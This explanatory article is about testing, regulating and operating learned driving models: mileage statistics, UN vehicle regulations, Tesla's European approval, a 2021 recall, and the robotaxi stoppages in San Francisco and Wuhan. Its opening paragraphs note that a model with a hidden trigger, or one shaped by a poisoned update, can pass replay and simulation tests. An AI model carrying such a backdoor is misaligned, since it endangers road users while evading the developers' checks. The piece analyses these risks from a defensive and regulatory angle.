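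Recorded traffic also can't react to the new model's decisions. Simulated traffic reacts only in ways that the simulator's designers have anticipated or its models have learned. Silent running exposes the model to real traffic and sensor faults, but the model still doesn't control the car. A model with a hidden trigger can pass all of these tests, because the trigger is unlikely to appear in them.

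The next step is a staged release, first to test drivers, then to a small group of customers and then to the rest of the fleet. If 1 per cent of a million cars receive the new version and each drives 30 miles a day, they cover 3 million miles in ten days. A fault that occurs on average once in 10 million miles has only a 26 per cent chance of appearing in that time.

The car should keep the previous version of the model so that it can roll back if the new one causes problems. If a server runs part of the network, the server has to roll back at the same time. If a poisoned update caused the problem, the developer also has to repeat the training rounds that followed that update, as it would to remove one car's influence after a deletion request.

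### How many miles are enough

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model fails less than once per million miles. If failures occur at random at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is

P(no failure) = e^(−λn)

The chance of driving n miles without a failure falls to 5 per cent when λn, the expected number of failures, is about 3. A developer whose cars drive 3 million miles without a failure can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one per million miles. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If one failure occurs, the same claim requires about 4.7 million miles.

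Testing for rare harms takes far more driving. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so showing that an updated model has a lower death rate takes 250 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars averaging 40 miles an hour, day and night, would need about seven years to cover that distance.

The calculation assumes that the software and the driving conditions stay the same. Strictly speaking, the miles are evidence only about the version that drove them, so a developer that releases a new model every month never collects seven years of evidence on any one model. The developer can argue that the old miles still provide some evidence about the new model if it behaves almost identically in replay and simulation. That argument is easier to make for a change to one separate program than for a retrained network, where any weight may have changed. Training only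 a small LoRA add-on changes fewer weights, but it can still change the car's behaviour in any situation.

**Personalised models** require much more testing. Because data differs between cars and regions, researchers often propose letting each car or region keep its own version of the model's last layers. If a developer maintains 1,000 regional versions and each needs 3 million test miles, the total is 3 billion. If every car has its own version, a car driven 10,000 miles a year would take 300 years to cover its 3 million. The versions share most of their weights, so some evidence carries over, but nobody has tested the exact combination of weights that controls the car. It is safer to personalise seat settings or route suggestions, or to let cars select from a few versions that the developer has tested.

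### Rules for updates

UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, requires a carmaker to show the approval authority that it can identify, reduce and monitor the risk of attack throughout a vehicle's life, including attacks through suppliers and servers. The regulation sets out what the carmaker's process must achieve but leaves the technical methods largely open. A company that trained a driving model across its customers' cars would therefore have to justify its own defences against poisoning.

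UN Regulation 156 covers software updates, and the EU has required all new cars to comply with it since July 2024. The carmaker must record which software its approved systems run, protect updates from tampering and assess before each release whether the update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the carmaker needs an extended or new approval before releasing it. If installation fails, the car must restore the earlier version or enter a safe state. This requirement doesn't cover a model that installs correctly but drives badly, so the developer has to plan for rolling back such a model.

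ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is voluntary guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it make a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the AI is safe enough. The argument has to cover the training data as well as the model, and developers should review it as they learn from cars in use.

Another UN regulation would cover automated driving systems, which drive without a person supervising. The responsible working party agreed on a draft in January 2026, and governments were due to vote on it in June. A new UN regulation normally enters into force at least six months after adoption, so this one could not apply before about the start of 2027. The draft combines an audit of the maker's safety management with a documented safety case, physical tests and reports from vehicles in use.

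These rules leave little room for a car that changes its own driving model overnight, because the carmaker would no longer know exactly what software the car was running. Federated learning can still comply if the car trains a separate copy of the model, sends the update from that copy, and keeps driving with the approved model until the developer has tested and released a new one.

### Tesla's European approval

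Tesla's driver assistance system FSD Supervised is the most prominent recent example of a large learned driving model assessed by a European authority. It steers, brakes and changes lanes by itself, but the driver must supervise it and remains responsible. According to Electrek (2026), the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved it on 10 April 2026 under UN Regulation 171, which covers such systems. The approval also relies on Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology.

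Tesla's *Article 39*, a summary of the company's evidence, states that the way the network chooses a path is incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". Tesla asked for five exemptions. Two let the system start manoeuvres without prompting the driver to hold the wheel, one on motorways and one on other roads. The other three let it start manoeuvres even after warning an inattentive driver, corner harder than the rules allow, and exceed the detected speed limit to match surrounding traffic.

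Tesla reports that its engineering cars drove 793,000 miles in eight European countries with no collision due to the system's performance. By the rule of three, this shows with 95 per cent confidence that such collisions occur less than once in about 264,000 miles. Ordinary drivers have serious collisions less often than that, so these miles alone can't show that the system is safer. The count also leaves out any collisions that the supervising drivers prevented.

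The file also describes more than 230,000 tests in six European cities, each covering a single situation such as a roundabout or a pedestrian crossing. None produced a safety-critical event. The pass rate at roundabouts was 98.9 per cent across 6,974 tests, or about 77 failures.

The largest body of evidence comes from nearly 2 billion miles that customers drove with the system in 2025. The rate of major collisions was 40 to 69 per cent lower, depending on the type of road, than in Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features. Tesla acknowledges that this comparison doesn't control for weather, traffic or time of day. Drivers may switch the system on mainly when driving is easy. The miles were also driven outside Europe, mostly in North America, and RDW says that the American and European versions are not comparable.

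RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes an assessment that went beyond Tesla's own figures. It lasted more than 18 months and included over 1,000 test runs, 3,000 hours of testing and data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving. RDW called the system safer than other driver assistance systems when it announced the approval, but "at least as safe" in the later explanation. It also required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. By the time of the explanation, nearly 40,000 Dutch cars had driven about 24 million kilometres without what RDW calls "relevant incidents". If that means no incidents that matter occurred, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of one per 8 million kilometres, again with a driver supervising.

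Outsiders can check only part of this. Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that Tesla asked for its safety file to stay sealed, and RDW says it can't always release commercially sensitive information. In the same article, a US congressman questions whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, which matters because the safety case depends on an attentive driver. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, argued in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that the system appears to go beyond even the planned amendments to Regulation 171.

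In November 2026, RDW approved modifications that Tesla had requested to the already approved system, along with a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that the system may now exceed speed limits by at most 10 per cent. An authority can read and approve a number like this, but it is much harder to decide when a retrained network has changed enough to need another assessment, since every release may alter the driving slightly.

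EU-wide approval of Tesla's assisted driving system needs a vote by the member states. The discussion was postponed, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026), and the meeting expected to consider approval will now take place on 15 December. France intends to vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that the European Commission has confirmed the system needs further safety changes first.

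### A recall within a week

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles and can release driving software without prior approval. The regulator checks afterwards and can demand a recall. A Tesla software release from October 2021 shows how quickly a developer can find and correct a fault under this system, and what can go wrong before the fault is fixed.

On 23 October, Tesla began sending version 10.3 of its FSD test software to customers in an early-access programme. Drivers soon reported false collision warnings, and some cars braked without reason. In its recall report, which covered 11,704 vehicles, Tesla traced the fault to a loss of communication between the two chips in the car's computer, which could happen when the car woke from a standby mode. The networks then ran irregularly and produced wrong estimates of other vehicles' speed. Replaying recorded scenes in a data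 centre would probably have missed this, because the fault depended on how the car had woken up and not on its camera images.

Within hours, Tesla stopped the release and returned cars to the previous version. It also temporarily switched off automatic emergency braking in some of them. A corrected version followed on 25 October, and four days later all but 17 of the cars had installed it. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the fault.

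## Driving on when the link or the server fails

Even a well-tested model is useless if it runs on a server the car can't reach. A car that uses a mobile link therefore needs a plan for losing it halfway through a manoeuvre. A robotaxi that drives entirely on its own computer also needs one if it depends on remote staff for advice. The best-documented mass stoppage so far was caused by overloaded staff rather than servers.

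### How a failure looks from inside the car

| Failure | Signs in the car | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| No coverage | No radio signal, often at a known place such as a tunnel | The link returns further along the road |
| Congestion | Good signal, but slow uploads and long round trips | Short messages, such as a call for help |
| Late answers | Answers arrive after their deadline | Advice that isn't urgent |
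| Failed edge server | Normal connection, but no reply from that server | A server further away |
| Regional power cut | Dark traffic lights and lost base stations | Perhaps a base station outside the area |

When the deadline passes, all five look the same to the car because it has no usable answer, and it has to react without waiting for a diagnosis. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds, 4.2 metres in 300 milliseconds and 139 metres in 10 seconds. The diagnosis matters afterwards because a tunnel may interrupt the link for half a minute, while a power cut may interrupt it for hours.

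A power cut is the worst of the five because it can disable the edge server, the base station and the traffic lights together. The car then has less help when junctions are harder to cross.

### From a missed answer to a safe stop

Suppose a server is advising the car as it approaches the cyclist and the parked van, and the link fails.

The car needs a local model that is already running when the link fails, like the fallback detector in *TURBO*. If the local model started only after a timeout and took ten seconds to load, a car moving at 50 km/h would travel 139 metres without a working detector. The planner should also use the local model's detections while the link is good, since even the large detector that found the pedestrian in *TURBO*'s street scene drew a wrong box around a distant vehicle. A cautious planner would brake for a pedestrian that either model detects.

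Every request should include the time the camera took the picture, and the server should return that time with its answer. The car can then work out the answer's age using only its own clock. How long an answer stays useful depends on what it describes. The cyclist's position is out of date within a fraction of a second, while the van's may be useful for several seconds and a road closure for an hour. The car can correct an old answer for its own movement, but not for a swerve the cyclist began after the camera took the picture.

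Switching between the two models can also cause problems. If the server's path passes a van and the local model's path waits behind it, a link that drops in and out would make the car pull out and back in again. The car can reduce this by returning to the server's path only after the server has met every deadline for, say, ten seconds. It should also keep tracking any object that only the server had detected, treating its position as increasingly uncertain, so that the plan still accounts for a pedestrian after the link drops.

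When the link or the server fails and the car falls back on its weaker local model, it should slow down. Suppose the server's model detects pedestrians reliably at 70 metres and the local one at 40. With half a second to react and moderate braking of 3 metres per second squared, the car can stop within 70 metres if it is travelling at about 69 kilometres per hour, but to stop within 40 metres it must slow to about 51. The operator can also shrink the service area, for example by not starting new trips on roads where the local model performs poorly.

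If the local system can't continue either, the car has to reach a minimal risk condition, a safe state that is usually a standstill. Braking from 50 kilometres per hour takes about 32 metres and less than five seconds, but finding a good place to stop takes longer. EVMagz, describing China's draft safety rules for automated driving, lists changing lanes, stopping clear of traffic and switching on the hazard lights as steps. The car has to be able to do all this without the link or the server, so the cameras, map and software for it have to be on board.

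### When the stop is the danger

A stopped car is safe only if the traffic behind it can stop or go around it. On a fast road the next driver may not react in time, and on a narrow street the car may block an ambulance.

The danger grows when many cars stop together. Suppose each of 1,000 robotaxis breaks down independently once in 1,000 hours. On average, one car stops every hour, and a small recovery crew can cope. If a shared server fails once in 1,000 hours instead, each car stops equally often, but all 1,000 stop at the same moment. A shared mobile network, software rule or team of remote staff can have the same effect. Stopped robotaxis can also trap each other, as happened in San Francisco, according to a legal analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator handles each car separately.

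### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But cars sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and cars waited in the road for replies.

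Such a queue can grow quickly. Ten workers who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 1,200 an hour. If 1,500 an hour arrive, the queue grows by 300 an hour, and after two hours a new request waits half an hour. The waiting cars add to the congestion, which may produce more requests.

According to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the state regulator, Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. These cars stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times, or about twice per car. Waymo says that the car drove on after 96 per cent of these stops, which leaves up to 64 in which someone had to retrieve it.

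The city's emergency dispatchers also had to reach the overloaded company. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. because the suspension didn't remove the cars already on the street.

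The driving computation apparently kept working. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent software failure in the cars. Remote assistance had too little capacity, and a rule made the cars send it too many questions. The mobile network may have contributed, because Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular service. Waymo blames the backlog and doesn't mention the network, so the share of stoppages due to lost signal is unknown.

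Waymo's product manager Chinmay Jain explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that the company can now tell its whole fleet about a regional power cut, so cars at dark lights no longer need to contact remote staff. One message per car is a much lighter load than thousands of requests, but each car still has to receive it. A car could also be programmed to infer a power cut from, say, three dark junctions in a row, which would work without a link.

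### Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on the streets of Wuhan. Police spoke of a "system failure", according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026). No injuries were reported, but other vehicles ran into some of the stationary cars. CarExpert's *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* mentions at least three accidents linked to the stoppage.

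FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes a passenger whose car hesitated as it set off, turned a corner on the correct route and then stopped. The screen showed a fault in the driving system and a message that staff would arrive within five minutes. After ten minutes the passenger pressed the emergency button, and the person who answered blamed a network fault. The door opened normally, so the passenger got out and left. A commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), describes another passenger who was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours and got no useful help from the emergency button or the screen's telephone.

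The same commentary attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud, which triggered the stop programmed for when the software can't continue. Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) considered this possible but also suggested a flaw in the algorithms. By September, Baidu had not published the cause. If the commentary is right, the onboard computers may have been able to drive, but a rule made the cars stop in the traffic lane when the link failed. Alternatively, some part of the driving may have needed the cloud. The Wuhan stoppage is strong evidence that a single fault can stop a fleet. But the passengers' accounts fit either explanation, so it is weak evidence about whether the cars relied on remote computing to drive.

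The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reports that China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits after the outage. It later resumed issuing them in some cities, and Apollo Go returned to outlying parts of Wuhan in August.

Some mass stoppages don't involve a link. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stood in a traffic jam near San Francisco's Presidio until some ran out of battery, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. On 18 November, Waymo paused its Bay Area service because of flooding. It had tracked the storm and already reduced the number of cars on the road, but two still got stuck, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. A better mobile connection would not have fixed the empty batteries or the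 flooding, though earlier orders to leave the area might have helped.

### Advice and remote driving

In remote assistance, a person answers a question or suggests a route, and the car drives itself. In remote driving, also called teleoperation, the person steers and brakes over the link.

Remote assistance can work over a poor connection. Operators often stream video, but eight still pictures of 100 KB each would arrive in about six seconds at 1 Mbit/s, and the reply might be a single word. That wait does little harm if the car is standing somewhere safe. Remote driving needs continuous video. At the compression Ghost used for its recordings, six cameras produce about 17 Mbit/s, and live video usually needs more because the encoder has less time to compress it. Link delay also adds to the operator's reaction time. With a delay of 300 milliseconds and a reaction time of 0.7 seconds, a car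 at 50 kilometres per hour travels almost 14 metres before it begins to brake.

US senator Ed Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff in February 2026. His office cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds reduced driving performance, and notes that no US standard limits the delay. The companies' answers showed that each sets its own threshold. All said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office doubts this after a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car. At Waymo, only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Its other remote workers give advice.

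An operator who drives by video has trouble judging distance. Zhang, Gurumadaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Case for Vehicle-Edge Collaborative Multi-Sensor Data Fusion for Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, propose SHARDED, a system that adds boxes and distances to the video. The car sends compressed video at 15 frames a second, along with camera and lidar features. An edge server combines the features, detects objects and marks them on the operator's view, but the detections never control the car.

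The system estimates how much data the uplink can carry and sends the most useful regions that fit, judging usefulness by distance from the car. Compared with sending sensor data, this halved the amount of data on average and cut it by more than 95 per cent in the best case. Zhang and colleagues tested the system on a public driving dataset, replaying more than 30 hours of measurements from commercial 5G networks. Accuracy in the table is mean average precision (mAP) for pedestrians, motorcycles, bicycles and traffic cones.

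| What the car sends | Transmission | Processing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detections and a sharper picture | 322 ms | 216 ms | 58.7 |
| Sensor data | 3,447 ms | 76 ms | 58.9 |
| All features and a compressed picture | 392 ms | 76 ms | 58.0 |
| Selected features and a compressed picture | 171 ms | 76 ms | 57.0 |

Sending sensor data is clearly too slow here, as the car would travel 48 metres during transmission alone. The advantage over detecting objects in the car is less certain. A list of detections is tiny, so most of those 322 milliseconds were probably spent on the sharper picture, and the gap would shrink if both methods used the same compressed picture. The processing time is identical whether the car or the server computes the features, even though their GPUs differ, so it may not include the car's share.

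Because the lidar features arrive late, the server shifts them by the distance the car has travelled since the scan:

shift = speed × delay

A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour moves 2.4 metres in 171 milliseconds. Correcting for this movement reduced the typical error in distance from 1.5 metres to between 0.9 and 1.3 metres, but the correction doesn't allow for the movement of other road users.

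The fastest version still takes longer than the 100 milliseconds that Zhang and colleagues cite as the industry's requirement for remote driving, and it applies to objects 30 to 50 metres away. They leave tests of how people drive with the system to later work. SHARDED may give a remote driver better information, but it can't help a car that has lost its link, because the video and the features travel over that link.

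### What may depend on a link

Anything the car needs in the next few seconds has to work on board, including detecting and avoiding people, steering, braking and reaching a safe stopping place. The doors must also work without a connection, as the Wuhan passenger's experience shows. A server can improve detection or advise on whether to pass the van, as long as the car has its own result ready to use. Remote assistance can depend on a link if the car can first get out of the way on its own, and training can wait until the connection returns.

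It is harder to decide whether an authority should certify a car that needs the link for ordinary driving. The best argument for certifying it is that a large model on a server might prevent more crashes than lost connections cause. Requiring the car to drive equally well offline would give up that benefit, or limit it to people who can afford the onboard hardware. The risk from a lost connection is also easier to limit in some places than others. A shuttle that runs at 30 kilometres per hour on a fixed route can stop within about 12 metres, and its operator can test the signal along the whole route. Railways already accept a similar dependence, since many European trains receive permission to proceed by radio and brake if that permission lapses.

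Railway signalling keeps the next train away from one that has stopped, but a car stopped in traffic has no such protection. The authority would also be certifying a mobile network that the carmaker doesn't control. A mobile operator can reconfigure its network or switch off an old one during the car's life. A link that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. A backup link just as reliable would cut that to about 32 seconds if the two failed independently, but a power cut can take out both, and for every car in the district.

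The case against relying on a server seems stronger for cars on ordinary roads, at least while nobody has shown the safety gain outside simulation. China's new rules also limit that reliance. The final draft, as 凤凰网科技 describes it, requires the car's own system to keep reasonable control when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves under set conditions without a person ready to take over, may not rely on remote staff for the driving itself, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The government issued the standard in August 2026, and The Standard's *China issues mandatory safety requirements for autonomous vehicles* gives 1 July 2027 as the date it takes effect. A car could still use a server under these rules, as long as it can manage without one. How demanding the rules are in practice depends largely on whether inspectors accept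 stopping in the middle of a ring road as reasonable control.

Testing one car with its link cut would not reveal the problem San Francisco had, because a single car would have received its answer promptly. SFMTA wants operators to expand their emergency plans as their fleets grow, and to rehearse them with the city in tabletop exercises and, if the city asks, on the road. In such a rehearsal, operators could cut the link to a hundred cars at once and measure how long the cars take to clear a route for an ambulance.
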